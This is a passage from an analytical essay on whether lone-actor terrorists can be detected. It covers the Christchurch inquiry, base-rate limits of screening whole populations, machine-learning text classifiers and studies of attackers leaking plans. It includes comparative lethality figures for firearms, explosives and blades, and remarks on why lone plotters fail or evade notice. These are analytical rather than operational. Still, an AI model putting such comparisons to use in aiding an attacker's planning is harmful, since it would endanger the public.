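The police had one occasion to ask about him, when he applied for a gun license. He had no close friends, but the application required two referees. One was a friend from online games who had spent about 21 days with him in person over ten years. The other was the friend's parent, who had spent about seven days with him. The commissioners found that the police had paid too little attention to whether the referees knew him well enough, and that the police licensing system fell short of required standards.

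Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski have since challenged the Commission's main conclusion. According to the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026), they compared Tarrant's writing habits with posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and identified about 400 posts over five years as his. The Commission had accepted his claim that he did not comment often on extreme right-wing sites. The research team's 2024 article in The Conversation, *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out*, describes two discussions from March and August 2018. The poster revealed that he was in Dunedin, complained about mosques there and in Christchurch, and told others who urged him to act, "I have a plan to stop it. Just hold on."

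If the researchers have the right man, the Commission was wrong about how careful he was, but the agencies might still not have found him. Wilson hopes the agencies can use his method to identify such people in real time, though he and his colleagues already had a seed. They started with Tarrant's name, travels and writing samples and worked backward. An analyst reading those discussions in 2018 would have seen an anonymous man in Dunedin posting on a board full of violent talk. He named places and said he had a plan, so his posts were a better lead than general abuse and might have justified more work, but they were still far from enough to identify a suspect.

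The critics also object to the question the Commission asked. Wilson and Dziwulski say its scope narrowed within weeks of the attack (1News, *Chch mosque attack inquiry asked the wrong question, researchers say*, 2026). Rogers (2026), in *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?*, argues that it examined what information the agencies held instead of what they should have known, so that ignorance became a defense. The published terms were somewhat wider, covering information "provided or otherwise available" to the agencies, according to a summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (*Information Sheet 1*, 2021). Posts on a public website were available in any ordinary sense, so the finding that no other information could or should have alerted the agencies now looks doubtful. The finding that they could have identified Tarrant only by luck has held up better.

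Governments can also influence luck. If more people reported what they saw, or more officials compared records, somebody would be more likely to notice a given step. The Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Looking forward* says that Tarrant's escape from detection does not mean all lone actors will escape it. It cites a study which found that local police or the public first discovered 80 percent of the terrorist attacks that American authorities disrupted between 1999 and 2009. But that study covered terrorist plots in general, and a plotter with accomplices gives the public more people to notice.

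### The price of working alone

A plotter needs more than secrecy. A lone actor gives up the help of group members who can divide the work, teach one another and catch mistakes. In the model, when a plot takes ten steps, the organizer's group of five stays hidden 60 percent of the time and the lone plotter 74 percent. The group is still more likely to succeed if its extra members make a plot that stays hidden about a quarter more likely to work. If all five members deal with one another, the increase must be about two-thirds. Four helpers would add little to a stabbing, but one person may have almost no chance of carrying out an attack that needs several specialists.

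Bomb-making illustrates the skill problem. In 21 of the cases that Ellis and colleagues studied, the perpetrator had downloaded a training manual. Only ten of these led to attacks with explosives, and only Breivik's bomb directly killed anyone. A manual cannot answer questions or spot a reader's mistake, although a chatbot may be able to do some of that. Mistakes can also expose a lone plotter. One man in the database was airlifted to hospital after injuring himself while testing a device, and his injuries led to a search of his home that revealed more devices.

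Most lone-actor plots kill nobody. In the CLAT database, 76 percent caused no deaths and 58 percent caused no injuries. The average was 1.99 deaths per plot, or 1.22 without Breivik, who accounted for 77 of the 195 deaths. Hallgarth cites similar figures for the United States, where 42 lone-actor attacks between 2006 and 2014 killed 52 people. Organized groups have killed far more people. The September 11 attacks alone caused 82 percent of all terrorism deaths in Western countries from 2000 to 2014.

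This comparison overstates how deadly groups are, because it sets their most successful attacks against the average lone actor. Many organized plots also kill nobody, including the failed ISIS plot against police in Stockholm. A fair test would compare the average of all group plots, including the foiled ones, with the average of all lone plots. The figures do support a difference between the worst attacks of each kind. No lone terrorist has come close to the toll of September 11, which required 19 hijackers, four aircraft and trained pilots.

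The exceptions include Tarrant, who killed 51 people, and the gunman who killed 49 at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, in June 2016. In the CLAT data, perpetrators with military training killed an average of 2.29 people each, compared with 1.47 for the rest, but Breivik, the deadliest, had no such training.

Firearms accounted for 89 percent of deaths in the CLAT data. Attacks with them killed 6.65 people on average, compared with 0.57 for explosives and 0.36 for bladed weapons. A gun is sold finished and tested, so a plotter can use one without recruiting anyone skilled at making weapons. Breivik and Tarrant also had plenty of time. Tarrant spent about 18 months preparing, and the Royal Commission of Inquiry noted that he could fund his activities himself. Time and money let one person do work that a group would otherwise share, but every extra month and purchase gave other people another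 chance to notice.

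## Searching whole populations for signs of an attacker

A security service with no seed can try scoring everybody instead. Software would compare each person's records, purchases or online posts with those of past attackers and flag anyone who scored above a threshold. Working alone would not protect a plotter from such a search, since it does not depend on whom he contacts. Jonas and Harper rejected this kind of pattern-based analysis. Their objection to the number of innocent people it would flag rests on arithmetic, so it applies whatever software produces the scores.

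### The base-rate problem

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 100 of whom will carry out an attack, and a test flags 90 percent of the future attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented and probably generous to the test.

The test flags 90 attackers and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 49,999,900 adults, or about 500,000 people, so about one flagged person in 5,600 is an attacker.

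Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of attackers whom the test flags, and *f* the share of harmless people whom it flags. The probability that a flagged person is an attacker is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.000002, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, about 0.018 percent of the people flagged would be attackers. Catching more attackers would barely raise that share, because a test that caught all 100 would still produce 500,000 false positives. For half of the people flagged to be attackers, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.00018 percent, or fewer than two people in a million.

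Investigating each false positive for one working day would occupy more than 2,000 officers for a year. The FBI put far more than a day's work into investigating Najibullah Zazi.

A flag from the same test is much more likely to be right if the test is used only on people whom someone has already reported. Suppose that relatives, teachers and others have made such reports to the police, and that 1 in 1,000 of the people reported is dangerous. Now *p* is 0.001, and a flag is right about 8 percent of the time. The improvement comes from the reports, which raised the base rate 500-fold.

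A service could also run a second and third test on everyone who failed the first, but these would probably rule out fewer harmless people than their error rates suggest. If all three tests had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, 81 attackers and 5,000 harmless people would remain after the second test, and 73 attackers and 50 harmless people after the third. But the mistakes would be related, because the tests would draw on much the same posts and records, so a harmless man who argues about terrorism online all day would probably fail all three.

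Real systems can have false-positive rates much lower than 1 percent. McKendrick (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, describes leaked details of SKYNET, an NSA program that analyzed the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan. The program looked for people whose phone use resembled that of a small group of known terrorist couriers. Its reported false-positive rate was 0.008 percent, at a setting that found only half the known couriers. McKendrick applies that rate to Pakistan's whole population and calculates that about 15,000 people would be wrongly identified. For the 55 million people in the data, the figure would be about 4,400.

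That is impressive for a statistical filter, but it still leaves thousands of innocent people on the list. Couriers should also be easier to find than lone attackers. Couriers do similar work for an organization, so their travel and phone use are probably alike, while lone attackers have no such shared routine. The NSA also had known couriers to learn from.

### How common the warning signs are

Bayes' rule requires knowing how often harmless people show a given sign, which studies of attackers alone cannot measure. Altay, Baykal-Gürsoy and Hemmer (2020), in *Behavior Associations in Lone Actor Terrorists*, searched data on about 190 lone actors in the United States for characteristics that tend to occur together, such as a criminal history and contact with extremists. Their patterns might help an investigator understand a suspect, but the data contained only attackers, so they cannot show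 how many harmless people fit the same patterns.

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 people in Britain, the United States and Western Europe to estimate how common the characteristics of lone-actor terrorists are in the wider population. The survey questions came from characteristics recorded in a data set on 125 lone-actor terrorists who had planned attacks in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015.

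People may lie about extremism or violence, so the researchers tried two ways of asking the sensitive questions. They asked 706 respondents directly. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many applied to them. Half of this group had an extra, sensitive statement in each list, and the difference between the two halves' average counts should have shown the share of people it applied to. The method failed, putting the share of respondents who had interacted with extremists online at minus 40 percent, so the researchers used the direct answers.

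The last column of this table applies the survey's percentages to the imaginary country of 50 million adults.

| What respondents reported | People asked | Share | Equivalent in 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of someone's extremist ideology | 2,108 | 22.6% | 11.3 million |
| Had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 706 | 19.6% | 9.8 million |
| Had expressed a desire to hurt others | 706 | 12.8% | 6.4 million |
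| Had interacted with extremists online | 706 | 10.9% | 5.5 million |
| Had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence | 2,108 | 7.8% | 3.9 million |
| Had access to a stockpile of weapons | 706 | 3.3% | 1.7 million |

A sign this common can do little to distinguish future attackers from other people, even if every attacker shows it. Suppose all 100 future attackers have engaged with extremist propaganda. Nearly 9.8 million other people have too, so a person who has engaged with it has about a 1 in 98,000 chance of being an attacker, compared with 1 in 500,000 for an adult picked at random. If a fraction *f* of the public shows a sign, it can raise a person's chance of being an attacker by a factor of at most 1/*f*. This limit is about five for propaganda and about 30 for a stockpile of weapons.

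Lone actors were more likely than people in the general sample to be unemployed and to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, military experience or a diagnosed mental disorder. But many of the strains that people associate with violence were more common in the general sample, including money trouble, a death in the family, difficult relationships and being disrespected or assaulted. Respondents in the general sample reported an average of 5.3 of the less sensitive items about recent circumstances, while the attackers had 3.2. Clemmow and colleagues conclude that no single factor easily distinguishes the two groups.

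The comparison of stressors is the weakest part of the study. Respondents described their own lives, while the researchers reconstructed the attackers' lives from court papers, news reports and similar sources. A journalist may well mention that a gunman had been in prison but is unlikely to find out that somebody broke a promise to him. The attackers probably had more stressors than the data show.

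The survey's respondents also did not represent the population. They were paid volunteers aged 18 to 50 from Prolific, an online panel, and people who answer internet surveys for money may come across more extremist material than others do. Some probably also interpreted the questions loosely, since 3.7 percent said they knew of an extremist who had committed an act of extremist violence, which seems far too many. The national totals in the table are therefore rough, but even a tenth of the survey's figure for propaganda would be almost a million people.

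### What the text classifiers were tested on

Recent proposals apply machine learning to what people write. Some of this research only classifies posts. For example, *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024) compared how well two kinds of language model detect and sort extremist posts. Classifying posts could help a website's moderators, but preemption requires a prediction about the author.

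*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for this kind of search. The authors work at QinetiQ, a British defense company. The paper's copyright line dates from 2020–2021, so its methods are older than its publication date suggests. The software converts each statement into a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier learns to use these numbers to label the statement as terrorist, extremist or "centrist". A tracking algorithm follows a person's statements over time and could alert an analyst when that person seems to be heading toward terrorism.

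They tested the classifier on 839 quotes from 48 people, taken from the public site Wikiquote. Politicians stood in for the general population. Three raters labeled 681 quotes centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist. The classifier detected 97 percent of the terrorist quotes and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the rest. Catching every terrorist quote raised the share wrongly flagged to 10 percent.

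One quote in 30 was terrorist, more than 16,000 times the base rate in the country of 50 million. Even so, these error rates imply about 27 correct flags and 41 wrong ones. Applied to the whole country, they would produce 97 correct flags and 2.5 million wrong ones.

The test was also easier than the task the system is meant for. By the paper's proportions, only five of the 48 people counted as terrorists. The researchers kept each quote out of the data used to train the classifier that judged it, but they don't report keeping out the speaker's other quotes, so the classifier may have learned to recognize particular people. The words most typical of terrorist quotes referred to the twin towers and other places that terrorists had already attacked, and talking about a past attack is very different from planning one. The tracking demonstration, which used Osama bin Laden's statements, has the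 same weakness. His early statements were classified as extremist but not terrorist, and those rated as more terrorist came after 2001, when he could already be identified without software.

In *Unifying the Extremes*, Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which Reddit users would join forums for incels, or "involuntary celibates", an online movement in which misogyny and calls for violence against women are common. They did not try to predict attacks. They compared users' posts with the wording of psychological questionnaires on extremism and reduced the results to 11 traits. They measured accuracy as the chance that a future member would score higher than an ordinary user, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. Accuracy was above 60 percent as early as ten months before joining and about 90 percent three to four months before.

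The result is real, but the test involved 82 committed forum members and 100 ordinary users, a base rate of 45 percent. If the method ranked future attackers equally well, 10 percent of the population would still rank above the average attacker, or 5 million people in the imaginary country. There is no reason to expect it to, because joining a forum is far more common than attacking anyone. Lahnala and colleagues also warn about false positives and stigma.

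*Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) presents software that estimates identity fusion from text. Identity fusion is an attachment to a group or cause so strong that a person cannot separate himself from it, and earlier research links it to a willingness to fight or die for the group. The researchers compared the software's scores with questionnaire answers from 85 people in Britain and Singapore who had written about a religious experience, and from 33 churchgoers in Singapore. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and were stronger when the researchers left out short answers. So the software seems to measure fusion to some extent, but a person can be devoted to a church without being dangerous.

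They also ran it on 18 extremist manifestos. They expected writers with personal grievances to score lower than ideologues, but the two groups scored about the same. This part of the study included no ordinary writers, so it could not show how many harmless people score as high. All three authors are affiliated with CulturePulse, a company that collected half of the manifestos.

Wright and colleagues make a good case against a rival method, the Violence Risk Index. Its developers tested it on the same manifestos they had used to build it, and acknowledged "a very high rate of false positives" without reporting the number. But the claim that the newer method improves "violence-risk prediction" by more than 240 percent needs similar care. *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (2025), which makes the claim, tested sorting pieces of ideological text into violent, extreme and moderate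 categories, not predicting attacks.

None of these projects scored people in advance and then waited to see who became violent. Such a trial would be very hard to run because, at two attackers per million adults, researchers would have to follow a million people to expect two attacks. A more practical test would mix the old posts of known attackers with those of millions of ordinary accounts and count how many harmless people the software ranked above the attackers. The 4chan posts that Wilson and Dziwulski attribute to Brenton Tarrant would suit this test, if the attribution is right.

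### Ranking people already reported

Defenders of scoring can accept all this and still want to score a smaller group. Police and intelligence services receive more reports than they can investigate, and a score might help them choose better where to start. McKendrick argues that accurate prediction could also reduce intrusion, since services would watch fewer people closely. Clemmow and colleagues think statistical scores may be most useful for setting priorities when services have many cases and few staff. Judging an individual calls for structured assessment tools, which guide a professional through the details of a case.

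The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a service has 10,000 reports and ten of the people reported are dangerous. The hypothetical test flags nine of the ten, along with 100 harmless people. Officers who start with those 109 will soon reach nine of the ten dangerous people, whereas 109 cases picked at random would probably include none. Because about 92 percent of the flags are wrong, a flag is a poor reason to arrest someone, but it can reasonably determine which files officers read first.

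The benefit depends on the test being as accurate among reported people as in the general population, and it would probably be less accurate. Many of the people reported will have said something extreme or frightening, so they will look more like attackers than the average adult does. When Lane and colleagues had their classifier sort quotes into all three categories, it misclassified 43 percent of the extremist quotes as terrorist. At that rate, the service would have to look at about 4,300 harmless people to find the ten dangerous ones, and a flag would only about double the odds that a person was dangerous. Their two-category version did better overall, but its 5 percent error rate combines extremist quotes with the much more numerous centrist ones, so it does not show how well the software would do with reports about extremists.

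Ranking might also lead a busy service to close a dangerous person's file because he scored low. In the example, one dangerous person is among the 9,891 whom the test did not flag.

McKendrick notes that before the 2017 Manchester suicide bombing, an experimental algorithm had flagged the bomber as someone who deserved closer investigation. This is suggestive, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many other people the algorithm flagged. Hindsight can make a weak method look good. For example, Jonas and Harper describe a list of 1,200 supposed threats, including five of the hijackers, that a data-company owner compiled after the September 11 attacks.

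Ranking is most useful when the list is already short. If PST had applied a test as accurate as the hypothetical one to the customs list of about 60 names that included Breivik, anyone it flagged would have had about a 60 percent chance of being an attacker, although nobody at PST could have known that the list contained one. Tarrant was not on any such list because nobody had reported him.

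## How alone lone attackers are

Brenton Tarrant was unusual among lone attackers in having no close friends. Most people whom researchers class as lone actors had relatives, friends or online contacts who knew something of their views, and some told one of these people about the attack in advance. Several researchers have concluded that the undetectable loner is largely a myth. They are mostly right about attackers' social lives, but intelligence services built network mapping to find accomplices, and many attackers who had friends or other contacts had no accomplices.

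### The case against the "lone wolf"

*End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017) suggests dropping the category "lone wolf". The researchers collected 125 cases from Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015. Most of the attackers had absorbed their ideas among other extremists and took few precautions, so the paper objects to a term that implies isolation and stealth.

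In their view, many attackers worked alone because they had failed to find partners, whether because of poor social skills, mental health problems or contempt for the people they might have worked with. Brunon Kwiecien, whom Polish authorities suspected of planning to attack parliament in 2012, had tried to recruit a cell and failed. David Copeland, who killed three people with nail bombs in London in 1999, may also have tried to recruit others. Failed recruitment is useful to investigators because anyone who turns a plotter down may remember what he proposed.

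Two smaller studies traced attackers' contacts in detail. Hofmann's *How “Alone” are Lone-Actors?* (2018) mapped the ideological, signaling and support networks of two lone actors over the 24 months before their first attack. An earlier report on the research, also titled *How “Alone” are Lone-Actors?* (2018), covers Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and Michael Zehaf-Bibeau, the gunman at Canada's Parliament Hill in 2014. Both men were part of larger networks. McVeigh's acquaintances had direct links to 75 percent of the members of his ideological network, while his relatives had direct links to only 3 percent, which suggests that his family knew few of the people who shared his politics.

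McVeigh is an odd example of a lone actor, though. Terry Nichols helped him rent storage space and acquire and build the explosives, so a study of his contacts was bound to find support. The earlier report also cautions that it is hard to generalize from two cases.

David Bright, Chad Whelan and Shandon Harris-Hogan studied who the attackers in five Australian attacks between September 2014 and the end of 2017 had relationships with, and what those relationships involved. According to Flinders University, they found that people who attack alone usually have ties to a wider network, which gives them varying amounts of ideological and logistical support. Bright warns that calling someone a lone terrorist can draw attention away from those links.

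### Attackers with a remote handler

The lone-wolf label is most harmful when somebody was directing the attacker. *The Myth of Lone-Wolf Terrorism* (Gartenstein-Ross and Barr, 2016) describes two bungled attacks in France. In April 2015, Sid Ahmed Ghlam, an Algerian student, called for medical help after shooting himself in the leg, and investigators learned he had been planning to attack churches. That August, Ayoub El-Khazzani's weapon jammed on a train from Amsterdam to Paris, and three American passengers overpowered him. Both men looked like amateurs, and observers generally called El-Khazzani a lone wolf.

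Abdelhamid Abaaoud, the ground commander of the November 2015 attacks in Paris, had directed both failed attacks. Gartenstein-Ross and Barr argue that officials who saw them as unrelated missed the organization behind them while it was preparing a much larger attack.

ISIS also had "virtual planners" who guided recruits remotely. Junaid Hussain, a British member of the group, was in contact with Elton Simpson before Simpson attacked a contest for drawings of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. Gartenstein-Ross and Barr propose sorting attackers by their connection to a group:

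- A group trains the attacker and sends him.
- A virtual planner helps him choose a target and a time, and gives technical advice.
- He talks to a militant group online but gets no specific instructions.
- He never communicates with such a group at all.

Most definitions would count the last two kinds as lone actors, since nobody directs them. Gartenstein-Ross and Barr say that extremely few of the jihadists labeled lone wolves belong to the last kind, but they give no count, and their examples come from a movement that included an organization that wanted to direct attacks. Their article appeared 13 days after a truck driver killed more than 80 people in Nice, so their suggestion that he had accomplices was nearly as provisional as the early reports that he had none.

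Contact with a virtual planner creates a link that network mapping could detect. If a service already watches the planner's account, each person he coaches is one hop from a seed, although encryption may hide the contact.

### How many attackers told somebody

Researchers use the term leakage when a would-be attacker reveals, deliberately or not, extreme views, an intention to attack or details of the plan. Estimates of how common leakage is vary widely.

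Some of the highest estimates of how often other people know about a lone actor's views or plans come from Gill, Horgan and Deckert's 2014 study of 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor attacks. Other people knew of the person's extremist ideology in 79 percent of cases, family and friends knew that he intended to engage in terrorism in 64 percent, and somebody knew specifics of his preparations in 58 percent.

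The CLAT figures are much lower. Ellis and colleagues found that 46 percent of their 120 perpetrators, from 30 European countries, leaked anything. Among those who did, 35 percent revealed only their ideology, 44 percent gave some indication that they intended to act, and 21 percent shared details of the attack. This means that about 30 percent of all perpetrators leaked an intention or details.

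Ellis and Pantucci (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism Policy Paper 4*, write that lone actors have "often announced their intent to commit a terrorist act." That overstates the finding, because only 30 percent gave themselves away, and some of those did so by accident. People around one man noticed injuries from his experiments with explosives, and another man's family found receipts for chemicals. Ellis and Pantucci's milder claim, that lone actors are "not as invisible as is sometimes assumed," fits the data better.

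The audience for leakage varied with ideology. Friends and family received 45 percent of the leakage by religiously inspired perpetrators but only 18 percent of the leakage by right-wing perpetrators. Right-wing perpetrators did 41 percent of their leaking online. Part of the reason may be that fewer religiously inspired perpetrators were socially isolated (9 percent, against 33 percent of right-wing perpetrators). Leakage did not correlate with age, although the researchers had expected younger people to be more careless.

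The FBI's *Lone Offender Terrorism Report* covers 52 attackers in the United States between 1972 and 2015. To be included, an attacker had to be the main planner and main attacker and to have radicalized mostly in the United States, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019) notes that in 25 percent of cases, at least one other person knew about the attacker's research, planning or preparation. But in every case, people around the attacker had expressed concern about his behavior, according to Security Magazine's *Report on Lone Offender Terrorism Reveals Common Traits Among Attackers*.

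Those two findings are compatible, because relatives can worry about a man's temper without suspecting a plot. Of the 52 attackers, 83 percent had previously been hostile or aggressive, and 96 percent produced writing or videos for others to see. Most of this material evidently did not reveal the preparations.

A fourth set of figures, from *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018), overlaps with the first. It covers 43 well-documented cases from Gill, Horgan and Deckert's data and 12 others.

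| | Gill, Horgan and Deckert | CLAT | Schuurman and colleagues | FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers or plotters | 119 | 120 | 55 | 52 |
| Includes plots never carried out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Includes pairs | Yes | Yes, and trios | No | One main attacker each |
| Others knew of extreme views | 79% | 46% (any leakage) | 86% | Not comparable |
| Others knew of an intention to attack | 64% | About 30% | 33% (unspecified attack) | Not comparable |
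| Others knew details | 58% | About 10% | 26% (specific intentions) | 25% (research, planning or preparation) |

### Why the figures differ

The FBI studied only attacks that took place. If a plotter confides in his sister and she calls the police in time, he is not in the FBI's dataset, though he could be in the other three. If 50 of 100 plotters confide in somebody, and police stop 20 of them but none of the other 50, then only 30 of the 80 who attack, or 38 percent, will have confided in anyone. The FBI's 25 percent may therefore understate the share of all plotters who let somebody know.

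The studies also define lone actors differently. *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025), from the American research organization CNA, notes that some studies include isolated pairs and others do not. Counting a partner as someone who knew of the plan would raise the figure. Gill, Horgan and Deckert also included members of extremist groups, who had comrades to talk to. But pairs cannot explain the whole gap, because CLAT has the lowest figures even though over a third of its perpetrators belonged to a pair or trio. Its researchers may not have counted a partner as a third party.

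Gill, Horgan and Deckert found that other people knew specifics of the preparations in 58 percent of cases, while Schuurman and colleagues found that 26 percent of attackers divulged a specific intention, such as killing a particular person. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, since most of the attackers in the second study were also in the first. An attacker whose brother saw chemicals in the garage might count under the first description but not the second.

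Missing information can greatly lower the measured rate of leakage. CLAT relied on public sources, which often contained little about a case. If 80 percent of attackers leaked but journalists uncovered only 60 percent of those leaks, a database would show a rate of 48 percent, close to CLAT's actual result. The 86 percent found by Schuurman and colleagues is probably too high for attackers in general, because they chose cases with plenty of information, and an attacker who talks to many people leaves more for journalists and police to record.

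*What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* used closed official files on lone actors in Britain and found that the vast majority showed signs of a grievance, growing intent, efforts to gain capability and attack planning. That makes it less likely that journalists invented the pattern, but a sign recorded in a file was not necessarily noticed beforehand.

Together, the studies make it likely that most attackers let somebody know their views. The studies agree much less about how many revealed a plan. Estimates of the share who revealed details of one range from 10 to 58 percent, and the two estimates near 25 percent measure different things.

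### Hindsight and the careful minority

All these studies begin with known attackers, so critics can object that the warnings are visible only in hindsight. After an attack, reporters question people who knew the attacker, and a remark that a colleague ignored looks like a warning, but reporters rarely question the colleagues of people who made the same remark and hurt no one. A third of the attackers Schuurman and colleagues studied had expressed a wish to commit an unspecified attack, such as by writing that they "wanted to kill someone," but 13 percent of the people Clemmow and colleagues asked directly had also expressed a desire to hurt others.

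Later retellings can make the signs look even clearer. Schuurman and colleagues found that 58 percent of attackers gave others the idea that they were involved in suspicious and potentially violent activities. *End of the Lone Wolf* describes the same 58 percent as having given indications of "actual violent intent," which is a stronger claim.

The objection is persuasive against leaks of ideology alone, and against the finding that people had been concerned about every attacker in the FBI data. It does not work against the most specific disclosures. One man in the CLAT data told his ex-girlfriend about his plan and showed her the weapons in his bag. Another told his parents, and a third described his plan to someone he was trying to recruit. All of these listeners could understand what they were told without waiting for an attack. Other messages are harder to judge. One perpetrator wrote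 on a far-right group's forum, "Watch TV on Sunday, I will be the star," which gave a day but no place, target or method.

The 10 percent of CLAT perpetrators who leaked details are good evidence that some plots were detectable. The 20 percent who gave some indication of intent are weaker evidence, because that category ranges from plain announcements to suspicious injuries.

Even a specific disclosure is useless if it comes too late. Tarrant emailed politicians and journalists about his attack only eight minutes before it began. Ellis and colleagues tried to establish when leakage occurred, but the information was missing or unclear in too many cases. Schuurman and colleagues estimate that leakage typically began months or even years before the attack, but they call their timings only suggestive.

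They also found that most attackers were careless. Only 26 percent took measures to keep the plot secret, 24 percent tried to hide weapons or explosives, and 6 percent protected their data. They lacked information on secrecy measures for another 18 percent, so the share who took them could be as high as 44 percent.

Careful attackers are few but can do disproportionate damage. Schuurman and colleagues single out Anders Behring Breivik and Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber," who killed three people and injured 23 over 17 years. They think secrecy helped make both men so dangerous, and conclude that the most dangerous lone actors may be the hardest to find. Better detection of plotters who talk about their plans could therefore prevent many attacks but still miss some of the deadliest.

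### Social ties and operational ties

A social tie gives an attacker company, ideas or approval. An operational tie helps with the attack itself, for example by providing orders, money, weapons or a place to hide. Schuurman and colleagues recorded both kinds among the 55 attackers they studied.

| Tie | Share of attackers | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to outside encouragement or justification for violence | 78% | 9% |
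| Had contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists | 62% | 9% |
| Socialized with leaders or authority figures in such groups | 33% | 16% |
| Belonged to or took part in such a group at some point | 31% | 4% |
| Had help with preparation | 29% | 7% |
| Had help with planning | 16% | 11% |

The first row includes people who only read or watched propaganda, so it does not always indicate a tie to another person. The operational links in the last two rows are much less common than contact with radicals. Someone outside pressed or guided the attacker to go through with the attack in only two of the 55 cases.

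About two-thirds of the attackers therefore had no known help with preparation. *End of the Lone Wolf* suggests that "truly lone attackers" are rare enough to be anomalies, which is hard to reconcile with this finding unless "truly lone" also means having no contact with other extremists. Even then, "anomalies" seems too strong, since 67 percent of the perpetrators in the CLAT data had never been active in an extremist group and 29 percent were socially isolated in some way.

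The result also depends on the sample. Schuurman and colleagues started with people commonly regarded as lone actors, and some of them turned out to have had help. This shows that analysts apply the label too freely, but not that people who plan and prepare without help are rare. CLAT cannot show how common such people are, because its definition excluded anyone who had direct support.

*Scattered Attacks*, a more theoretical article, likewise describes most lone actors as "not that alone" and notes that many have personal ties to radical networks. A service that traces a known extremist's contacts could well find such a person, but would have difficulty telling him apart from the other contacts. Many of the group members that Schuurman and colleagues studied were on the fringes, according to their peers, so ranking contacts by their dealings with one another, as the NSA did, would tend to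 put them near the bottom.

Some attackers also cut their ties shortly before they act, according to JISS (2025), an Israeli research institute. A network search would then show a marginal contact who has stopped communicating, as people also do when they lose interest in extremism.

Operational ties are better evidence of a plot, but an investigator needs a reason to look at them. Calls between McVeigh and Nichols would have meant little to anyone who did not already suspect one of them. JISS adds that the help an attacker gets may be as slight as buying materials or passing on information, with no organization involved. Such a helper may be unknown to the police and may not know what he is helping with.

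Lone actors also leave fewer traces of other kinds. Schuurman and colleagues cite a study of 476 terrorist incidents in the United States in which groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors. CNA (2025) reports that researchers consider lone individuals harder to catch because of their limited footprint. Both findings are consistent with frequent leakage, since an attacker who does little to prepare can still tell a relative about the plan.

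In Schuurman and colleagues' sample, authorities already suspected 27 percent of the lone actors of involvement in terrorism while the attacks were being planned and prepared. Investigators had a name to start from in those cases, but following the suspect's contacts would often have led to people who shared his opinions and had no part in his plan.

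## Tips from families, bystanders and online services

Tracing contacts cannot give police a first suspect, but a call from a lone plotter's relative can. Researchers call anyone in a position to notice warning signs a bystander, such as a parent, a colleague, a teacher or somebody online. Since many attackers tell someone something beforehand, bystanders could in principle expose a large share of lone plots. But a warning stops an attacker only if several people each make the right decision.

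### How a tip gets lost

A bystander has to understand what he has seen and then decide to report it. An officer has to record the report and send it to the right office, where an analyst has to pick it out from all the others. An investigator then has to find enough evidence to act. If each of these five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, 33 percent of warnings lead to action. If each succeeds 90 percent of the time, 59 percent do. Three bystanders who each had an independent 33 percent chance of getting the police to act would together have a 70 percent chance. The real gain from extra bystanders is probably smaller, because friends of the same man tend to see the same things and can talk one another out of calling.

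Most people who know an extremist have good reason to hesitate to report them. More than a fifth of the people Clemmow and colleagues surveyed knew of someone's extremist ideology, and hardly any of those extremists will ever attack anybody. A father who reports his son's opinions will therefore almost certainly involve the police needlessly, and his son may never trust him again. If he has found chemicals or heard a date for an attack, he has a much stronger reason to call, but he also has more to lose because his son may already have committed a crime.

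In *Building on Clues*, Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011) advise police to build good relations with local communities and to avoid racial, religious or ideological profiling. Profiling damages trust among people in or near radical movements, who are well placed to hear of a plot. The advice is sensible, but the researchers inferred it from the number of plots that tips had exposed and did not test what makes people call. A parent would probably also call sooner if they expected the call to lead to an assessment or treatment instead of an arrest.

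For the same project, the researchers interviewed 20 police officers, analysts and intelligence agents in 2010 about what happens after a report comes in. Every organization had its own form, often with free-text answers that were hard to search. Analysts relied largely on experience and found telephone tips especially hard to assess. None of the organizations regularly used a rating scheme.

When in doubt, staff tended to pass a report up to the FBI or a joint terrorism task force. This lowers the risk that an analyst dismisses an important report, but it also fills federal databases with weak leads. Staff rarely learned what became of the reports they passed on, so they could not tell which kinds were useful.

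Strom and colleagues propose judging a tip by how threatening, atypical, significant, credible and specific it is. Warnings from relatives will often not be specific, because relatives may know the person much better than his plan. Before the attempted airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009, the bomber's father told State Department officials about his son's extremist views, recent disappearance and possible travel to Yemen. The tip was highly credible, and officials opened a file at the National Counterterrorism Center. But they did not add the son to the main terrorist screening database because they lacked specific information.

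A specific tip can fail too. Almost a year before the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado, somebody complained that one of the future attackers was bragging online about building bombs. Police found a small bomb near his home that matched the online description. They prepared an affidavit for a search warrant but never carried out the search.

### What first exposed plots

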